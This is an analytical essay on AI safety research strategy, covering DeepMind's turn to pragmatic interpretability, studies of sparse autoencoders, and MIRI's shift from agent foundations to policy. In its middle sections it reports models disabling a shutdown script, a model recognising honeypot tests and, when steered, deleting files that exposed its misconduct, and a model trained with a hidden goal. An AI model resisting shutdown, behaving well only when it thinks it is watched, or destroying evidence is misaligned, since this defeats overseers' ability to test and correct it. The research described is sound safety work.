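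The other reason was slow progress. Google DeepMind's team lists several obstacles to reverse-engineering networks completely. SAEs still leave a reconstruction error, and larger SAEs keep revealing new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. When researchers disable one component of a network, others compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. And models now reason at length, call tools and work over many turns, so there is much more to explain. The team also thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and particularly values work that would be useful in that time.

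Few groups list the beliefs they consider load-bearing, but this team lists two, that its main priority is for AGI to go well and that its work should pay off within about ten years. It adds that it would take roughly the same approach with other goals, and that quick feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away. By Dewar and colleagues' standard, then, neither belief is quite load-bearing. The plan seems to depend more on an assumption the team mentions in answer to an objection, that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. If they don't, success on today's models may be little evidence that the approach will work on those systems.

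### Rules for ending a project

The team concluded from its SAE work that researchers fool themselves easily, so most of its new rules are about feedback. A project should have a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for AGI, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. To measure progress, researchers choose a proxy task, such as suppressing the behaviour in a current model. The task is good enough if success would convince them that they had moved towards the North Star. Lower reconstruction error fails this check because the team can't say which goal it would serve.

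Researchers then try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed to be confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. They stopped there, without examining its activations. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.)

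Some projects start from curiosity, without a proxy task. For these, the team recommends setting a time limit on exploration in advance. The team itself aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and to drop it if it isn't. By the end of the period, the researchers should have found a task that confirms what they think they have learned. If they haven't, they may extend the period once, by a fixed amount of time.

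These rules are abandonment criteria for projects, since they combine a date, a result to look for and a commitment to stop. They are not strict, however, because "signs of life" is a matter of judgement, and the team also says that readers can treat the deadline as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas or see progress. Researchers who drop an approach can spend the next two weeks on a different approach to the same problem.

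A strict version of the rule could end good work. One project supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, began with only a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" persona is. The researchers explored without a clear goal for a month or two before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the persona. Only then could they ask a testable question, such as whether holding that direction at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak. Two weeks and one short extension might not have been enough. Google DeepMind's team accepts that Lindsey's group can relax the rules, because it has good judgement and is among the first to see inside new models, but expects many readers to have neither advantage.

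The announcement sets no comparable rule for pragmatic interpretability as a whole and no date for a review. The team thinks people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on practical tasks. It could have set a similar test for its own agenda, such as promising to reconsider if methods that did well on one generation of models repeatedly failed on the next.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

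The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested the model on 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that each offered a chance to misbehave. In one, the model could delete audit files that exposed its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80 percent of cases it wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised one.

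Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested, then steered the model away from them one at a time. At every token, steering replaces the model's activation vector x with x − αv, where v is the direction and α is a chosen strength.

The researchers derived four of the directions from contrastive pairs. They gave the model two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the final-token activations for the second from those for the first. Ten more directions were SAE units, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". As a control, they also steered against ten random SAE units at the same strength as the other SAE units.

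All 14 directions made the model write less about being tested, and some made it misbehave. The effect depended heavily on the evaluation:

| Evaluation | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
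| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Google DeepMind said in its summary that steering revealed a misalignment rate of roughly 8 percent. This was the highest rate from 14 directions on one of three evaluations, and most directions gave between 0 and 5 percent. Anthropic concluded more mildly that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that it had also improved on its predecessor. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* likewise warned readers against concluding that the model was secretly misaligned.

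Steering might also have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. A direction might mix awareness of tests with something like ethical caution, so that removing one removes the other. Or steering might make the model reason worse. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the written deliberation that normally accompanies such behaviour. In the control, random directions produced no misaligned actions, which counts against the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first. Both groups acknowledge the first explanation but think it unlikely to account for the result.

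The DeepMind team also uses this experiment as evidence about SAEs. It says that the best method was a contrastive vector from one pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite the effort researchers had put into them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic did not design the experiment to compare the methods. It scaled the SAE directions to a standard length but left the contrastive ones unscaled, and it chose the steering strengths by trial and error. In a second experiment, on 50 longer conversations run by an automated auditor, one SAE unit ("Fake or suspicious content") and one contrastive vector ("fictional" against "real") both increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. On that evidence, the two methods look about equally good.

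If a contrastive vector and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) perform equally well, the vector is still the better choice for a group that hasn't trained an SAE, because it needs only two sentences. But Anthropic already had trained SAEs, so trying their units took little extra work. Google DeepMind's team similarly says that whether a method is simple depends on which tools a group already has.

### Different hopes for the method

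A tool that helps in an audit but doesn't beat a two-sentence baseline will disappoint people who expected it to transform the field, but it may satisfy those who wanted one more way to look inside a model. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of. SAEs did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

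Anthropic mainly used SAEs and related methods for discovery. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers noticed four of the ten SAE units because these had become more active on misalignment tests during training, so nobody had to specify them in advance. Anthropic also developed cross-layer transcoders, which apply the same idea to a model's computations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transcoder receives the input to part of a layer and learns to predict that part's output using only a few active units. A cross-layer transcoder does this for many layers together, which lets researchers trace how units in early layers influence units in later ones. Anthropic used this to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer.

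Google DeepMind's team credits this line of work with real discoveries, including evidence that models plan ahead, but there is less evidence on whether simpler methods would have found the same things. In one exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, but the researchers also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents revealed the goal, so the DeepMind team suspects that some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

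The hope of discovery also helps explain why DeepMind released a new set of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, less than three weeks after announcing its pivot. The release covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders and versions tuned for chat. McDougall and colleagues, whose paper is dated September 2025, say they were responding to a surge of outside work using SAEs to study complex behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority, but hopes other researchers will find the tools useful.

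This is consistent with the March decision to keep SAEs as one tool among several. The new SAEs also use a version of the Matryoshka training method that had encouraged the team in March. In its publicity, Google DeepMind (2025) was more ambitious and hoped the release would speed up work on protections against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal opinion, Gao argues for trying to understand networks completely, a much larger goal than building a useful tool. He compares current methods to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks full understanding would help most when behaviour alone can't settle a question about a model, such as whether it is scheming. He also expects AGI to look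 very different from current models. Researchers who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know which changes would break it.

His main evidence concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for one behaviour. In 2022, researchers described a circuit that a small model, GPT-2, uses to choose the right name to finish a sentence about two people. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, even though it left out another major part of each layer. Gao's team trained new models to have sparse connections, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

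Gao's team also tested its circuits slightly more strictly than the 2022 team had. It replaced each part of the model outside a circuit with that part's average value and checked that the model still behaved as before. It averaged over the model's general training text, while the 2022 team had used examples of the task, so the replaced parts in Gao's test could pass on less information about the task.

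The comparison between the two circuits is imperfect, as Gao acknowledges, because his team built models to be easy to explain while the earlier one explained a model that already existed. He doesn't expect this method to scale to the most capable models. His nearer goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which might then teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. (The Alignment Research Center, another research group, has set a challenge at a still smaller scale, to explain models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.)

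One reader asked what full understanding could mean, since AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in their head. The reader argued that answering only specific questions doesn't avoid the problem, because a person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated the answer. If Gao would accept good but incomplete arguments, the reader saw little reason to call the goal ambitious. But the reader liked most of the research described as ambitious and thought it more likely than other work to apply to future systems. This suggests that the dispute is partly about how to describe the goal, and that people on both sides might fund similar projects.

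### How long to wait

Google DeepMind's team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time and investment. One supporter of Gao's post argued that people should call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. Gao's circuits meet that standard more easily than they meet the DeepMind team's wish for results within two to five years.

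Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied to the DeepMind team's post by objecting to choosing research by its expected payoff at all. He argued that for the most important breakthroughs, it is almost impossible to explain in advance how the work would lead to the desired outcome. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years.

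The example of Newton and Darwin leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing. But it does identify a loss that the project rules can't measure, because nobody learns what an abandoned project would have discovered. In an appendix to its post, Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the very large successes, and reports that its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks some of the field should work this way, but it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it, so it recommends that the next researcher do something more practical. That recommendation depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team admits it finds hard to tell.

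Ngo's comment also complained more broadly that much of AI safety had become "marginalist" and no longer even aimed to solve alignment. Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's safety plan, replied to this complaint that many people do think such work can reduce the risk substantially, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. His examples of work that could prevent a catastrophe were monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

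Ngo then said that "marginalist" had been a poor word because it covered both work meant mainly to persuade politicians and engineering that tries to make models safer without a principled understanding of them. He accepted that such engineering might reduce risk but thought this would require luck, since it can also do harm. He considered interpretability one of only two robustly good areas of AI safety, and feared that the pragmatic version would drift from science into engineering, and perhaps then into persuasion.

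Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's view that catastrophe is less likely than not. He argued that in a complex situation where neither success nor failure is close to certain, many different actions, including engineering, should improve the odds. Ngo could still be right if people are very bad at telling which actions help. Better SAE results would do little to settle this argument, since the two disagree about how safety research reduces risk in general.

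### Which test is fair

Gao agrees that research needs good feedback, but he wants to measure understanding itself. In one of his tests, researchers predict a unit's activity from a written explanation of when it becomes active, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still performs as well. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind that anyone can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them stricter.

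In the terms Raso and colleagues use for signposts, Gao's strongest tests are relevant but can't yet show progress, while the DeepMind team's proxy tasks do show progress but people dispute their relevance. One reader gave the example of prefilling, in which a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer and lets the model continue. The model sometimes then reveals information it would otherwise keep secret. Prefilling works well on current models, but a more capable one might recognise the trick, so the reader proposed testing methods on models trained to know about it. The DeepMind team warns in its post that specially constructed models can have odd quirks that won't generalise. One person who defended the post's view in a reply nevertheless accepted such models for testing a narrow prediction about future systems.

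Several studies from 2026 examined the standard measures of SAE quality. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose underlying directions they knew. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of SAE on the data and counted how many of the directions each one recovered.

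When some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real models, all four SAEs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active, recovered 43 percent, and its recovery was almost perfect when every direction was equally common. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss nearly all the right concepts, although how many it misses depends on its design.

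The researchers next trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. If the usual metrics measure what an SAE has learned, the partly random versions should score much lower. On Gemma 2 2B, the partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge.

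One of the three handicapped versions, which matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability, was only partly random, because training could still turn each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity to a target from zero to 0.6, so this version could still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful concepts, which is a more cautious claim than saying that SAEs find none. Their conclusion supports the DeepMind team's criticism of its own 2024 measures more directly than it supports the team's decision to do less SAE research.

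Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable units are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them on both. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.30, meaning that in roughly 65 percent of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The researchers then chose which units to steer with by measuring how much each one changes the model's confidence about the next token. This raised steering scores by about 52 percent over the best earlier selection method of its type, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

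The result is encouraging for steering with SAEs, since some earlier failures may have come from choosing the wrong units. But the 52 percent gain is over another way of choosing SAE units, so it doesn't show that SAEs beat a contrastive vector. The result also undermines one of the main reasons for using SAEs, the expectation that units people can understand would give them better control.

The most favourable result comes from image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well SAE units matched concepts that people had labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than an untrained SAE or random activations, which is good evidence that training finds some human concepts, at least in images. However, an untrained SAE is easier to beat than Korznikov's partly trained ones, and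 several other measures did not clearly separate trained SAEs from the untrained and random baselines. One of those measures gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

None of these studies tests whether SAEs help people notice something unexpected in a model, which is the use that both Anthropic and the DeepMind team still see for them. A fair test would need a problem whose answer the researchers don't know, a comparison group without SAEs, and data with no documents that reveal the answer.

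### The advance record

The December 2025 pivot gets the lowest grade, "nothing found in public", because the DeepMind team had published no statement of what would lead it to give up complete reverse-engineering. The team now says that in 2024 it would "certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer against awareness of tests, but it said this after seeing the result, so the statement doesn't raise the grade.

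A single project run under the new rules could get the highest grade if the team publishes the start date and the result it is looking for. Pragmatic interpretability as a whole and Gao's agenda each have a stated goal but no threshold. Gao names an interpretable GPT-1 as a target, but gives no date by which he expects one and no result that would persuade him to stop.

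## MIRI's move from technical research to policy, 2017 to 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, spent about ten years on the kind of fundamental research that Richard Ngo defends. From 2013 its researchers worked mainly on mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. By January 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and had made policy and public communication their priority.

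MIRI ran two main research agendas in these years. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that a project had "largely failed", referring only to the newer agenda.

| | Agent foundations | The 2017 push |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement of the agenda | 2014 | 2018, in outline |
| Method | Mathematics | Software experiments guided by theory |
| Results | Many published | Mostly kept private |
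| When MIRI's leaders gave it up | June 2024 | December 2020 |
| Reason they gave | Unlikely to yield significant results in time | Too slow, with the underlying cause uncertain |

### Agent foundations and logical induction

*MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) starts from the premise that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. In the agenda's introduction, which *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces, MIRI's researchers argue that theoretical work done now would make it easier to design aligned systems later. The agenda therefore depended on the assumption that the theory could be developed before the systems existed and would be ready when developers needed it.

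Much of the work concerned what MIRI calls embedded agency. A system that acts in the real world is part of what it reasons about, whereas a program that plays Go can treat the board as separate from itself. The real-world system is also smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another.

A reasoner of this kind can't work out every consequence of what it knows, so it faces logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, describes this as the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify. For example, if nobody has computed some very distant digit of π, a sensible person would give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that it is a 7, even though the answer is already fixed. Standard probability theory does not allow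 this, because it requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows. Under that rule, anyone who knows the definition of π should already be certain of every digit.

MIRI's best-known result on this problem, logical induction, replaces that requirement with a weaker one, based on a market that trades in mathematical statements. On each day n, the market sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for a share in the statement φ. The share will be worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly establishes which statements are true. Any reasonably fast computer program may act as a trader and bet against the prices.

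Each day, the prover's results so far rule out some ways of assigning true or false to the statements, and a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment that remains. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and remaining assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a fixed amount for the chance of unlimited gain. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit them.

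Suppose the market kept pricing the claim "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.05, for one distant digit after another. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who bought a share each time would pay 0.05 for something worth 0.10 on average and would profit without limit. Prices that nobody can exploit must therefore settle near 0.10, unless some fast program can find a pattern in the digits. MIRI's researchers proved that an algorithm can produce such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

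Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained that this work was meant for "deconfusion" rather than practical use. Deconfusion means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Infinity, for example, confused even the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can handle it because later mathematicians found the right concepts. According to Soares, logical induction made it possible for the first time to write down how a reasoner might in principle assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and he thought this was a useful hint about how real AI systems might reason. Future developers would benefit indirectly, by understanding the alignment problem well enough to state it precisely.

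### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy found in 2016 that an agenda with this aim is hard for an outsider to assess. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work and received five results, four of them on logical uncertainty. The selection favoured newer staff, as Open Philanthropy had requested. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer.

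The reviewers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Summarizing the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviews were poor evidence against the agenda. But its prediction also meant that it had not accepted the reviews as a test its work could fail.

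The advisers also generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgment is close to what RAND calls a signpost, because it describes in advance a development that would make the agenda less valuable. But outsiders wrote it, and MIRI did not adopt it.

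Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It said publicly that it expected to reassess MIRI more deeply in two years. It also said that before renewing the grant, it would probably need to see a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from a separate machine-learning agenda that MIRI had announced that May, or some other new benefit.

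Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI after one year instead of two, with $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two reasons. The first is that a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Nobody of similar standing with an interest in AI safety had previously been so enthusiastic. The second is that Open Philanthropy had by then made other grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of its approach.

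Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. One favourable review strengthened the case for MIRI, as the 2016 conditions required, but those conditions were loose enough that a single enthusiastic expert could largely satisfy them. In February 2019, a committee recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

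### The 2017 push and the decision not to publish

In its 2017 fundraising post, MIRI announced that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations, and linked this to recent changes in its strategic view. Soares gave a fuller explanation in November 2018. He thought a very capable system trained by gradient descent, which reduces a neural network's errors through many small adjustments, would be too opaque to align in practice. The new programme looked for other foundations for AI that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. It also tried to make some parts of thinking fully understandable, and to study in software some alignment problems deeper than any tested that way before.

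The push therefore depended on more assumptions than agent foundations did. Agent foundations aimed at a better understanding of reasoning, which might be useful to developers whatever methods they used. A replacement for gradient descent would help only if MIRI could make it work broadly enough and the developers of the first very capable systems then used it.

MIRI also changed its mind about who could do the work. Previously, the only way it knew to speed up its research was to hire a rare type of mathematician. Soares now thought that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, and that more staff would bring faster progress. MIRI had set a public target of ten new researchers in 2018 and 2019. By May 2019 it had three, and MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) lowered the most likely total for the end of 2019 to between six and eight. MIRI published no comparable figures for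 what the researchers would achieve.

The 2018 post also announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private unless it decided to release a particular result. One reason was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which makes errors visible but doesn't speed up the calculation. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it could safely publish them all. But probability theory, which can't classify pictures of cats by itself, was central to the discovery of methods that can. It is hard to know beforehand which kind of discovery a piece of research will produce.

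Another reason was speed. MIRI researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas they might be unable to share, and reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Soares also expected early results to be of little use to others. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which became useful to most scientists only after James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations.

Soares also expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and money, and would get less scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. Donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved support. He still thought the policy would make research significantly faster overall.

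He was optimistic about the programme itself, writing that nobody involved expected the research to "die soon" and that some hoped it might eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. He acknowledged that the evidence for progress came mostly from abstract arguments, with little from demonstrations. Readers had to trust the judgement of the few people who could see the work.

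### The verdict of December 2020

In December 2019, MIRI still reported "steady progress" on the new directions but was disappointed by the concrete results. By December 2020 it was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

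He did not know why. The team might have executed the idea badly, the problem might be very difficult, or the theory might be flawed. If the team was at fault, another group could try again, and if the problem was difficult, more time might solve it. Only a flaw in the theory would be a reason to drop the approach permanently.

MIRI dropped the projects even though many people there, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought somebody might rescue the work. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline. He argued that if research was too slow for the time left, it was better to switch to something with a real chance of affecting the first very capable systems. Attempting a rescue would have taken time away from looking for a better plan. Some staff left, some tried to save parts of the work, and others moved to new experiments.

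The failed assumption was therefore about pace. MIRI began the push thinking it "very possible" to resolve enough confusion before anyone built AGI, but three years later its leaders thought they were moving too slowly for that. The 2020 statement gives no measure of the pace and no estimated date for AGI, so an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from disappointing research and how much from a shorter estimate of the time left.

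This verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI's COO, Malo Bourgon, named two theoretical frameworks as the most interesting public work of the year. One was Cartesian frames, by Scott Garrabrant, which does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which describes how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. But agent foundations and the failed push had much in common. Soares had written in 2018 that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work. The push's failure is therefore weak evidence against their shared idea that work on basic concepts would eventually lead to practical methods.

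Because MIRI kept the work private, outsiders cannot check the verdict. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked for a list of projects and budgets, which projects had failed, and whether MIRI had been right to try them. An employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason for the lack of such lists. The employee said that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, and that it mainly looks for donors who accept this.

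The employee, giving a personal opinion, called one failed research push "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. This is probably the push that began in 2017, though the employee dates it to 2020 and 2021. The failure alone doesn't show that the bet was wrong, but to judge it, an outsider would need to know what chance of success MIRI gave the project at the start and what evidence it had. The employee added that MIRI's internal estimates of success seem well calibrated, but gave no figures.

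MIRI's admission of failure is still credible, because it depends on donations and had little to gain by exaggerating how badly its largest project had gone. Outsiders can reasonably accept that its leaders lost hope, but they can't use this to decide whether anyone else should try to build AI without gradient descent.

The non-disclosure policy may have slowed the work. Abram Demski, a researcher on the agent foundations team, later wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, though he noted that others at MIRI disagreed. Soares had predicted that the policy would speed the work up, but the project failed at least partly because it was slow. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how fast the project would have gone in public.

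### Regrouping and the turn to policy

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leaders looked for more promising plans while supporting both agent foundations and the 2017 directions on a smaller scale. They debated other researchers and wrote about why they thought the situation was so bad. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see a way out through hard work alone.

As a result, MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Bourgon, by then CEO, explained the change in January 2024 in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI's first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Communications would support this aim. Research would continue, but probably with a lower priority.

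Two beliefs had changed. First, MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no further discoveries. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long AGI would take to arrive. The median was nine years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The median falls in 2032, within the 20 years in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought agent foundations research especially unlikely to help.

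The other belief was that governments and the public would not take the danger seriously enough to act. MIRI had long considered an enforceable international halt so difficult that it put more hope in technical work. In 2023, however, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* got a better reception than MIRI had expected. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader asked attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to work than any other plan he knew of.

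MIRI was thus choosing between two approaches that it thought were unlikely to succeed, and a small change in either one's chances could have reversed their order. One staff member disagreed and added a note to the update. This person accepted a short-term push on policy but thought that MIRI's long-term advantage lay in research, particularly research that could support regulation. Regulators needed to know how to measure whether a system was safe, and few people were working on that. The staff member also expected more impact over the next one to three years from persuading scientists and the leaders of AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation.

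MIRI's research agendas had depended on having enough time, and a halt would provide more, so the new policy was what RAND calls a shaping action. That might seem a reason to keep the theorists, who could use the extra time.

### The end of the agent foundations team

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced they grew increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's work and mentioned no error in it.

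Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process and then his search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had nevertheless advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to.

No known result had refuted agent foundations by then, for example by showing that logical induction was wrong or that a theory of embedded agency was impossible. According to MIRI, researchers had also solved some of the original problems. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the first version of one of them, the tiling agents problem, which is to determine when a system that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety.

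Lack of time was only part of the reason for the decision. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the announcement asked why MIRI would end this research if it was campaigning for a pause, since the benefit of a pause is the extra time it gives researchers. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The January update had given a further reason for pessimism, which was that Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, even a long pause would not make the existing team's work a priority.

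So MIRI's leaders had dropped at least two assumptions. They no longer expected to have enough time to solve the alignment problem, and they doubted that today's researchers could solve it even with more time. The second change is harder to explain by events, because no research result or new model shows how difficult the unsolved part of a theory is.

Demski identified a different weakness. He wrote that MIRI's private research had always involved an idea that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but that it was never clear, at least to him, what that would be. The plan therefore implicitly assumed that a good enough result would somehow reach the people building AI and change what they did. More time would not fix this, and researchers could solve every problem on the agenda without affecting how AI was built.

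A MIRI employee has since defended agent foundations as a "slam dunk at the time", because the team did a lot of good research and many of its ideas have become fundamental to how people discuss agency in AI. Those are real achievements, but they don't resolve the doubt Open Philanthropy's advisers raised in 2016 about whether the ideas would reduce risk. Wide use in discussion is not much evidence that they would.

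MIRI's deadline doesn't fully rule out the case for continuing the research. A commenter on the June announcement pointed out that AI systems may speed up alignment research before they become too dangerous. If so, a theory that would take people decades might be finished much sooner, provided someone had already defined the right problems. The commenter had first wanted to persuade MIRI to keep the team, but after talking to its members concluded that they would do better in an organisation that believed in their work. The members had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda at that point.

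Demski planned to continue with the tiling problem, which he describes more broadly as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An answer might show when an AI system would keep its own safety properties and when people could justifiably trust it. He also planned to work more openly, with video calls that anyone could attend. Infra-Bayesian research has continued outside MIRI too. ALTER, an Israeli organisation that had hosted some of it, reported new work in mid-2024 and hoped that a British government funding programme would support more.

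### MIRI's work since 2024

MIRI ended 2024 with a communications team, a technical governance team and much less alignment research than before. The governance team had commented on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and on a framework for AI risk proposed by four senators. With just over two years of reserves, MIRI cancelled a fundraiser planned for that year. Its public position had also hardened, and MIRI (2024) now described extinction or a similar catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

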